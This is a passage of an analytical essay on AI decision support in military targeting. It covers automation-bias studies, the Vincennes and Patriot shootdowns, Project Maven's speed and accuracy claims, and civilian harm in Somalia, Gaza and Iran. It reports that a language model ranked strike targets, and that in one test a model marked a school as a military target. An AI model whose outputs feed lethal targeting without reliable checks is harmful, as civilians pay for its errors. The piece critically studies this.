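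Confidence in one's own ability had a simpler effect. People who got every practice aircraft right switched their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent of those who got none right. The exception was advice from a well-tested human analyst, which people followed about 24 per cent of the time however well they had done in practice.

### What officers say about trust

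Surveys ask officers how much they would trust an AI system if they had one. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the armed forces draw many of their future generals and admirals. He used a conjoint experiment, described in *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026), in which each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a war against an equal opponent. The descriptions varied at random in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its precision, the degree of human control and the number of civilian deaths. The officers rated their trust in each technology, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

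Civilian deaths had the largest effect on trust, which was 0.31 lower at the highest level of deaths than at the lowest. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with a system that shared control with a human. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation, and American regulation raised it almost as much. It made no clear difference whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space, or whether China or Russia also used it.

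Lushenko takes these results as evidence against the view that service members defer uncritically to machines. The results show that officers hold considered opinions, but they provide little evidence about deference, because nobody in the survey received a recommendation to accept or reject. The descriptions also included how many people had died and how far the technology had helped the mission, neither of which a commander knows when deciding whether to trust a system. Although the paper is about strategic decisions, the officers rated technologies used for tasks such as strikes, intelligence collection and relaying communications, so their ratings are weak evidence of how they would treat advice in a war room.

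Lushenko acknowledges that a questionnaire cannot reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep that come with a crisis. The sample was also small. In the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, he reports nearly 100 good responses from officers who were convenient to reach, and says they do not represent the American armed forces as a whole.

Other surveys have found similar attitudes. Lushenko and the philosopher Robert Sparrow surveyed cadets for *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (2024). According to Kahn and colleagues, military respondents in this line of research are willing to trust AI in principle but conservative about how to use and oversee it. *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* reports that students on the Finnish General Staff Officer Course, surveyed in 2023 and 2025, strongly supported AI for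 demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop". This usually means that a person supervises the system and can step in, but does not have to make each decision.

The cadets in the West Point study also answered questions about their attitudes, so their stated views can be compared directly with their behaviour. They were both more enthusiastic and more worried about AI than the public. Net agreement (the percentage who agreed minus the percentage who disagreed) that AI has many beneficial uses was 88 among cadets and 73 among the public. Net agreement that AI is dangerous was 36 among cadets and 16 among the public. The public tended to think AI more accurate than humans, with net agreement of 27, while cadets leaned slightly towards disagreeing, at minus 7.

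Kahn and colleagues combined the answers into a single trust score, which was almost the same for cadets (0.61) and the public (0.59). Yet the public followed wrong advice more than twice as often, and in this data a person's trust score did not predict whether they would. An officer who says that humans must always have the final word may still accept a wrong label with seven seconds left. An army that wants to know how its officers will treat a system's advice should watch them use it. Questionnaires are better suited to finding out what officers would object to.

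### The crew of the USS Vincennes

None of the cadets was afraid of dying or had to coordinate with a crew. Both conditions were present in two well-documented disasters, which involved older automation, not modern machine learning. Investigators studied these cases because they went wrong, so they are not evidence of how often such failures happen.

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues present this as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's AEGIS combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected its output.

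The official record contradicts the claim that the crew rejected a correct identification from AEGIS, because the system had not given them one. In his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that AEGIS had collected accurate sensor data but that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify types of aircraft. Identifying them remained a matter for human judgement.

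The crew of the Vincennes misread or misreported correct data. The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. A sailor checked the airliner's transponder, a device that answers radio queries about an aircraft's identity, and picked up a signal that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was not sending that signal. The sailor had set his equipment to query the area around the airfield, and it did not automatically follow the airliner, so he may have picked up another plane's reply. He reported the airliner as an F-14. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the operations room disputed the identification.

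Shortly before the captain fired, another member of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might. Three others supported him, though perhaps not independently. The recorded data show that the aircraft was climbing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, investigators found that the crew had also misread AEGIS data on speed and bearing. The captain had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the possible threat, and he gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

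Crowe doubted that the correct altitude would have changed the captain's mind, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, did not answer warnings and was still low enough to attack. But Crowe was defending his own forces, and he had at first told the public that the plane was diving outside its normal air corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation found the plane was climbing inside the corridor.

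In Endsley's terms, the crew failed at the lowest level, which is perception. They misread the aircraft's height and direction, although the information was on the ship. Telling them to trust the machine more would not have helped much, because they believed they were reporting what it showed. Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing the words "ascending" or "descending" on the large display, so that crews under fire would not have to work this out from a series of numbers. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci also announced psychological testing for AEGIS operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

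### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that the system had classified one aircraft as a missile attacking its radar and the other as a ballistic missile. The crews relied on these wrong identifications.

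The Board found that Patriot batteries operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Trusting it made sense in a heavy missile attack, when operators would have no time to check each track. The Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

But the nine missiles arrived among some 41,000 coalition flights, more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. Real targets were so rare that the Patriot had the same problem as the invented detector described earlier. Dozens of batteries observed those flights, and the Board estimated that a Patriot could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy on millions of occasions. An error rate of one in a million would have been enough for a tragedy. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly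 fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of 11 targets.

It is harder to say whether the crews could have known that the classifications were wrong. The transponder system for recognising friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Links to other radars were so weak that a battery could be, in the Board's words, "very much alone". This could leave a crew with little to check the screen against. With better information, it might have noticed that the supposed missile was an aircraft.

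The shootdowns therefore involved reliance on a wrong classification, but automation bias in individual operators was only part of the cause, because much of the reliance was Army policy. Kahn and colleagues warn in general terms that standing procedures could require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Their experiment could not detect this, because nobody had ordered the cadets to follow the advice.

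### Whether training reduces automation bias

The Patriot case also shows that training can make the problem worse. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to track friendly and enemy aircraft had deteriorated. According to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, the Army Research Laboratory recommended giving operators more effective control and reconsidering how much expertise they needed. The Defense Science Board also wanted operators more involved, which it said would require changes to software, displays and training. More human control carries a risk, because a crew that pauses to question a real missile may not stop it in time.

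There is less good evidence that training helps than coverage of the West Point study suggests. The study compared cadets, who had received both military and AI education, with civilians who differed from them in many other ways. It did not train anyone, although Defense One's headline was *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that training to reduce automation bias "could be effective" and that the cadets were probably not representative of the average member of the military.

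A proper test would assign cadets at random to take the training before or after the experiment. A fairly small test would be enough. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 18 to 8 per cent, researchers would need about 180 trials with wrong advice in each group, treating the trials as independent. At the West Point rate of about one such trial per cadet, each group would need about 160 cadets. It would need far fewer if every round included AI advice. The course that supplied the volunteers had 529 cadets.

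The content of the training probably matters more than the number of hours. Kahn and colleagues, reviewing earlier research, report that the most effective measures get users to check a system's output for themselves. They also report that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A cadet can check a wing shape against a guide in a few seconds, but a staff officer needs some other source to check a predicted enemy attack or a plan with 500 actions, and training cannot supply that source.

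It is harder to keep checking software that is reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. In the West Point experiment, half of the advice was wrong, though the cadets received no feedback that would have revealed this. An officer whose system is right 99 times out of 100 might agree with it for weeks before meeting an error. Exercises could include deliberate errors for officers to practise catching, but a test with ten pictures in 12 minutes cannot show how long the effect would last.

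## What the record of systems used in war shows

Armed forces that use AI in combat often publish how many targets they struck and how fast, but rarely how often the software or its users were right. Most evidence about harm to civilians comes from journalists and monitoring groups, who usually cannot tell which strikes involved AI.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven is about staff numbers. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, matched the performance of an American targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the Iraq war in 2003. That cell handled time-critical targets, which may move or hide before anyone can strike them, and was reputed to be the most efficient targeting cell in American military history.

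Her account draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors, and on a visit to a development exercise in June 2023. The corps refined Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find, select and fire at practice targets. The comparison is therefore between exercises and a war, and the practice targets were not hidden among civilians. "Performance" here means efficiency, the standard that General Michael Kurilla, an early champion of the project, used to judge the developers' progress. Probasco writes that targeting by hand leaves room for error, but the comparison includes no error rate for either cell.

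Probasco wrote that the Iraq cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff. A later CSET paper makes the stronger claim that the work had required a team of that size, but nobody has shown that the cell needed that many people.

Army leaders hope to use Maven to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. A cell of 20 people doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time.

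Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, makes an even larger claim, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He says that preparing about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, while one person prepared twice as many for the 2026 war with Iran in two weeks. That would make each person at least 1,300 times as productive, yet Sankar puts the gain at 50 times, measured against the adversary. His figures also don't count the people who had built up the target data over the years, or measure whether the targets were correct.

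### Where the 5,000 targets a day come from

According to GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson, whose book on Project Maven appeared in 2026, says that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

The number has a different meaning in other accounts. Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 Targets a Day*, which relies on an extract from the book, reports that American forces hit 5,000 targets a day and attributes the figure to officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven programme. Lungo's *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the book, cites one official at the agency, who told Manson that language models had made it possible to identify and hit 5,000 targets a day.

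The official was describing capacity. Newsmax reported that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated that American forces struck 300 to 500 targets a day in the war with Iran once the campaign had settled down. That is at most a tenth of 5,000. Aircraft, missiles and the number of worthwhile targets also limit a campaign, so faster software may not produce more strikes. None of the accounts gives the share of the 5,000 that would be genuine military targets.

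Manson also describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first but came to accept it. Working at this pace, he found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. Manson believes the speed is eroding people's ability to cross-check.

His story resembles automation bias, but a reviewer would also keep clicking "accept" if the software were almost always right. To tell the two apart, the Army would need to know how many of the targets he accepted were wrong and whether he could have discovered the errors. The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said at a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that people supervising several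 systems have the time or information to challenge a recommendation.

### The few figures on accuracy

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects with roughly 60 per cent accuracy. In a Bloomberg article of February 2024, Manson reported a similar figure for Maven's identification of tanks, compared with 84 per cent for soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps. On that evidence, people were more accurate than the software but much slower.

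The 60 per cent figure is hard to use. If it means that Maven finds six of every ten tanks, it doesn't show how many tractors Maven also labels as tanks. It also doesn't measure how well soldiers perform when they work with Maven, and the software may have improved since 2024.

The first Maven models did much worse. According to Manson, they detected fewer than 30 per cent of objects correctly in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and sometimes fewer than 10 per cent. She told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, in one early case, found it too hard to tell kinds of object apart and settled for two classes, people and vehicles. Experienced analysts watching drone video could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, but an algorithm that labels the carrier "person" in either case does not help commanders meet their duty to distinguish combatants from civilians.

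Maven's users could sometimes spot its failures. Soldiers told Probasco that they had noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed, and had worked with its developers to improve it. They had regular exercises where they could notice such problems and developers nearby, but a headquarters in a fast-moving war may have neither.

### Somalia before and after Maven

If Maven made targeting more accurate, civilian harm per strike might have fallen where American forces introduced it. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) worked with Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, to look for such a fall in Somalia. According to Manson, Maven arrived in December 2017 at the Baledogle airbase, where American special forces were stationed.

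Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises his analysis and is the source of the table's first three rows. The last row follows from those three.

| Alleged American strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
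| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilians killed per strike, minimum | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, and the higher toll per strike for the other 19. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

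The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from one in seven of 64 strikes (about nine) to one in five of 153 (about 31), but these numbers are small. If the risk had not changed, chance would still produce a gap this large about a quarter of the time, assuming the strikes were independent. Researchers would need about 600 strikes in each period to detect such a difference reliably.

Shabibi concludes that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data support that conclusion, but they do not show that Maven increased harm, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed. He also writes that AI's role is almost impossible to establish across enough cases, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it.

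### Looser rules and other causes in Somalia

The most important alternative explanation is a change in American rules. Shortly before Maven arrived, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Commanders there had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. It also used private contractors more.

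Strikes were already increasing before Maven could have had any effect. Purkiss (2018) counted at least 161 American strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times as many as the year before. Maven reached Somalia only towards the end of that year. The period before Maven also includes months under the looser rules, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the rules from that of the software.

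Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a wider investigation of 884 air operations between 2007 and May 2025. The investigation linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm commanders may accept. It also relies on comparing periods and places that differed in many ways, but it makes the rules a plausible explanation for at least part of the rise in Somalia.

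A better test would include a place where the same rules changed but Maven did not arrive:

effect of Maven = change in harm with Maven − change in harm without it

The rise from 14 to 20 per cent in the share of strikes harming civilians in Somalia does not show whether Maven increased or reduced harm unless it is compared with the change in a similar place where Maven was not used. If, hypothetically, the share there had risen from 14 to 22 per cent, the Somali figures would suggest that Maven had reduced the share of harmful strikes by two percentage points. If it had stayed at 14 per cent, the same figures would suggest that Maven had increased the share by six points.

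### How reliable the Somali counts are

Airwars compiles its records from American and Somali news, military statements, human-rights groups, official replies to information requests and Somali posts on Twitter. *Back Again How Airborne Strikes Against al Shabaab Further U.S. Imperialism* (2023) used these records to identify 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab and al-Qaeda. US Africa Command had claimed 245 of them, and someone else may have carried out some of the other 84.

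The problem is worse in Somalia because several countries bomb it. Horn Diplomat cites a UN analysis of 74 air strikes between January 2016 and October 2017, which caused 57 civilian casualties. The UN described only 14 of those strikes as "US supported". Shabibi's count is much higher, at 64, though it covers a different period and uses different definitions.

Airwars publishes minimum and maximum estimates because its sources disagree about how many people died, and Shabibi used the minimum. According to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020), Airwars then estimated that between 71 and 139 civilians had been killed in Somalia since 2007. Shabibi's two periods cover only four of those years, but their minimum is 104, already higher than the earlier minimum of 71 for the whole period. New evidence or broader criteria could explain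 the increase. If researchers later found more evidence about strikes after 2017 than about earlier ones, better records would account for some of the apparent rise in deaths.

With totals this small, even the choice of starting day matters. Amnesty International alleges that a strike on 6 December 2017 killed five civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. Those deaths would fall before or after Maven's arrival depending on the day in December chosen as the start. An American official quoted in the article rejected Amnesty's conclusions altogether.

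In 2020, Airwars counted at least 71 civilian deaths, while Africa Command acknowledged two. Its commander, General Stephen Townsend, had led the coalition against Islamic State in 2017. At that time he called Airwars' claims "often unsupported by fact" and said that his own forces assessed every allegation in detail, according to Somaliland Current's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties*.

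Africa Command has also sometimes admitted harm it had first denied, and it accepts an allegation only if the evidence makes it more likely than not to be true, according to UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes*. In an inquiry published by The Intercept (2023), the Pentagon acknowledged that a strike in 2018, after Maven's arrival, had killed a woman and a child.

The two sides often disagree about who the dead were as well as how many died. Horn Diplomat describes a strike in southern Jubaland in which relatives said seven members of a family died, including small children, while officials said everyone killed was an extremist. An analyst would record seven civilian deaths or none, depending on which account they accepted.

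Shabibi's article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Palantir told him and Airwars that its "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war, but offered no figures to support this.

It is also unclear how well Maven worked in Somalia. Its developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country, so the very low accuracy in unfamiliar terrain may not apply there. But Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. Manson writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there, which may have made Somalia an attractive place to try out immature software.

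### The vehicle at Barisha

Aggregate figures cannot show what happened between a detection and a strike, but a case from Syria gives a little more detail. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. In *Maven's dawn*, his Airwars version of the article, Shabibi writes, citing Manson's book, that Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it.

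Helicopters struck a vehicle carrying three people that night. Barakat, a farm labourer, told the American broadcaster NPR that his friends were driving him home from work at an olive press. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, blew off Barakat's right arm and partly disabled his left hand. The American military rejected his claim. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

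If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. In Endsley's terms, the software improved perception, but someone fatally misjudged what the vehicle meant. The commander might have left the three men alone if he had not known they were there. Better detection can therefore cause harm when people do not become comparably better at judging who the detected people are and what they intend.

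The account leaves out most of what the commander knew. He had troops on the ground a few hundred metres away and may have had other reasons to think the vehicle was a threat. It is impossible to say how much the detection contributed to his decision without logs showing what label Maven gave the vehicle, the label's confidence score and how long anyone watched before the attack.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

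The Israeli systems used in Gaza are the only ones for which insiders have publicly described an error rate, the time spent checking targets and a limit on civilian deaths. One of these systems, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Another, Lavender, rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group.

The journalist Yuval Abraham reported on Gospel in November 2023 and on Lavender in April 2024, in the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six anonymous intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct.

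Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats this as a "10% false positive rate", but Abraham's sources meant that one in ten people on the list did not belong there, or about 3,700 of the 37,000 names. A false positive rate is the share of civilians whom the system wrongly marked. If Lavender had marked 10 per cent of a million civilians, the list would have had at least 100,000 names.

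The officers who checked the sample judged whether people were linked to Hamas, not whether it was lawful to attack them. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, and Abraham's sources said that the system sometimes marked police officers, civil-defence workers and militants' relatives. The 90 per cent figure therefore depends partly on how broadly the checkers defined a militant.

One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was male. At that rate, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Checking a target's sex would catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man marked by mistake, so human approval of this kind adds very little to the software's accuracy.

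The sources also said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant on the list, and of more than 100 for some senior commanders. Officers had set these limits, and many civilians would have died under them even if Lavender had made no errors, because the army often struck people at home with their families.

The Israeli military disputes much of this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify or predict who is a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that being listed in the database does not make a person a confirmed target, and that analysts must examine each one independently. The two sides may partly be describing the same software in different terms, since a program that combines records and ranks people can be called a database. The main factual dispute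 is how much independent checking took place, and the military has not published the logs that could settle it.

The military has been more open about Gospel. A statement on its website said that the system produces a recommendation for an analyst, and that the aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. Such a match would be poor evidence of accuracy, because both may rely on the same faulty intelligence or the analyst may follow the machine. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the general staff, gave another measure of volume when he said that the military's target centre generated 100 targets a day with AI in 2021, compared with 50 a year in the past.

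Later reporting changed the emphasis of the first accounts. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued hours after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The permission was therefore part of the general rules for strikes and came before the wide use of Lavender. The Times also reported that officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building from mobile-phone use in the neighbourhood, without watching the building. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had followed the law.

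In Gaza, as in Somalia, the army loosened its rules and expanded its use of AI at nearly the same time, so the effects are hard to separate. The earlier wars there are poor comparisons because they were shorter and had different aims. According to Shorouk, an Egyptian newspaper, Manson argues that such systems may raise civilian losses by making strikes faster, easier and more numerous, even with some human review. The war is consistent with her argument, but the army might have bombed about as heavily with weaker software and the same orders.

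Estimates of the overall share of civilians among the dead also vary widely. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health authorities had counted 53,000 deaths. Fighters would then make up about 17 per cent of the dead. The military called the figures incorrect, and a list of names omits unidentified fighters. Israeli officials had publicly claimed that nearly 20,000 militants were dead, which would raise the share to about 38 per cent. How accurate the targeting appears depends greatly on which figure is right.

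### The pace of the war with Iran

American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* reports about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours and more than 2,000 targets in the first six days. American officials put the total at 11,000 after about a month.

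These figures imply that the number of targets fell sharply after the opening day, to about 200 a day for the rest of the first week, and then recovered to an average of nearly 350. Maven was available throughout. A first-day total also depends on the target lists that staffs prepared before the war and the number of aircraft and missiles they had gathered. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that the pace is not necessarily the result of AI.

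Central Command, which ran the campaign, has said that AI cuts work that used to take hours or days to as little as seconds. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. His spokesman told Bloomberg that the technology "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster". The command has published figures for speed but none showing that the decisions were smarter. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

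Even Maven's share of the campaign is uncertain. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes and links to a Reuters article of 20 March. That article cannot be the source for the 13,500 figure, because the official count was only 11,000 at the end of March.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to UN and Iranian officials cited by Military Times, it killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12. Other reports give tolls from just over 150 to more than 175.

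The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. Reuters found that the school had its own website and was active on social media, so anyone with an internet connection could have discovered the building's civilian use.

Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence, supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, that did not show the school. Former military officials told Semafor that humans, not AI, were to blame because they had fed old data into Maven. The Albanian news site Albeu, in *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*, said Bloomberg had reported that outdated intelligence and excessive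 reliance on Maven both played a part.

These accounts agree that the data was old but differ about the software's role. Maven could have worked as designed and displayed a former military building as a current one. It could also have ranked the building highly, or presented the record without a warning about its age. Or it might have made no difference, because the staff would have struck the same coordinates from a paper list without Maven. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and whether a human had verified it. By 24 March they had received no official explanation.

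Early coverage concentrated on Anthropic's language model Claude, which was then part of Maven and the subject of a public dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Military Times reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to Lewis-Kraus in *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of his New Yorker article, the technology writer Kevin Baker argued that this attention distracted from Maven itself and from how the military had reorganised targeting around it. TechYes quoted a related argument that some people failed to update a database and others built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal.

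The argument about speed is plausible but needs evidence that a slower process would have caught the mistake. Old maps and target lists caused errors long before AI. Spending ten minutes checking each of 1,000 targets would take 167 staff hours, or just over eight hours for a cell of 20. A staff preparing for the first day of a war could do that if its commander required it. If nobody made the check, the commander's procedures are partly to blame, along with any software.

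An AI system might have marked the school as a target even with more recent images. The testing company Vals AI showed current models satellite pictures of the site from 2024 and 2025, one of which included children in a playground, and asked them to mark or rank military targets. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69 per cent of ordinary trials, according to Albeu, though results varied greatly between companies. Anthropic replied that the test measured image recognition and did not concern any real military operation, Actualno reports in *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели*.

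Anthropic is right that the test cannot explain the strike, because Opus 5.5 did not exist in February and Maven combines a model with other software and data. But the result suggests that one proposed remedy, giving a model new images and asking it to confirm the target list, might falsely reassure staff about the same school. The school's website would be better evidence than more overhead images.

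### Evidence that AI has reduced harm

Maven's supporters had serious reasons to expect it to save lives. Manson reports that they hoped it would improve accuracy and better protect civilians and American and allied troops. Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the project, persuaded the leaders of the AI company Clarifai with this argument, and another person he introduced to Manson said that the United States regularly makes mistakes in war. But people may make the same mistakes, or different ones, when they use AI.

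The strongest operational evidence for Maven's accuracy comes from Ukraine. After Russia's invasion in 2022, American analysts passed the Ukrainians "points of interest", locations where they had detected possible Russian equipment. Manson was told that the analysts were far better than the Ukrainians at finding mobile missile launchers. In one case, Ukrainian forces hit a launcher 18 minutes after receiving its location.

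This is evidence of better assessment of the situation as well as speed, because somebody had to find a real launcher before it moved, but it deserves the same caution as the evidence from Somalia. The Americans had satellites and trained analysts that Ukraine lacked, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the software. The people who described the success had helped to achieve it, and one hit does not show how many points of interest were wrong. A missile launcher is also easier to recognise as military than a man in a village or a converted building.

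Finding launchers could protect civilians by preventing attacks on Ukrainian cities. Counts of civilian casualties at the strike site would not include that benefit, or any benefit if Maven led a commander to cancel an attack. Supporters could document cancelled attacks by publishing how many strikes staff called off after the software showed a school, a family or a friendly unit, and whether later checks found that the software was right.

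The same logs would help to test the critics' claims. For each proposed target, they would need to record the age of the intelligence, the software's recommendation and confidence, the time a person spent checking it, any decision to reject it and what investigators later found on the ground. At the congressional hearing in September 2026, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa urged policymakers to ask whether they can audit a system's decisions afterwards, and warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex system produced a recommendation. If a system does not save this information at the time of the strike, declassifying its records years later may not recover it.

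## Moral arguments about having and using the advantage

Even if armies published the missing logs, and the logs showed that officers make fewer mistakes with a decision-support system, people could still disagree about whether an army should have the system and how it should use it. There are four main arguments in that disagreement, and each depends partly on facts that nobody has yet established.

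### The argument from precaution

The main moral argument for using AI starts from the duty to take precautions:

1. A commander must take every feasible step to avoid killing people who are not lawful targets.
2. Officers who use this system wrongly kill fewer people than officers who work without it.
3. The commander has the system and can use it at a reasonable military cost.
4. So the commander must use it.

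The law professor Eric Talbot Jensen (2020) comes close to this position in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*. Writing about autonomous weapons, he argues that the law should demand the best possible application of its rules, whether a human or a machine achieves it. He quotes Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of protecting civilians but is not an end in itself. Chapa (2022) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and The Just War Proportionality Principle* that armed forces have a moral duty, where possible, to help commanders predict the good and harm an attack will do. The war-crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia put a similar duty on commanders, who must direct their forces to use "available technical means to properly identify targets" (quoted in Wolf, 2025, *Applying Precautions in Target Verification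 with AI Decision Support Systems*).

The claim that officers wrongly kill fewer people when they use the system is empirical, but supporters often assert it without proof. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defense secretary, said in 2023 that AI can improve the "quality and accuracy" of commanders' decisions as well as their speed. An article in War on the Rocks suggests that AI could estimate civilian casualties and how likely an option is to prove ethically acceptable. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, is more careful. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, she says AI could help armed forces improve their record, with humans still accountable.

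To prove that the system reduces wrongful identifications, researchers would have to compare officers who use it with officers who do not, on targets whose true identity is later established. If the system cut the rate from 10 to 5 per cent, they would need about 435 targets in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

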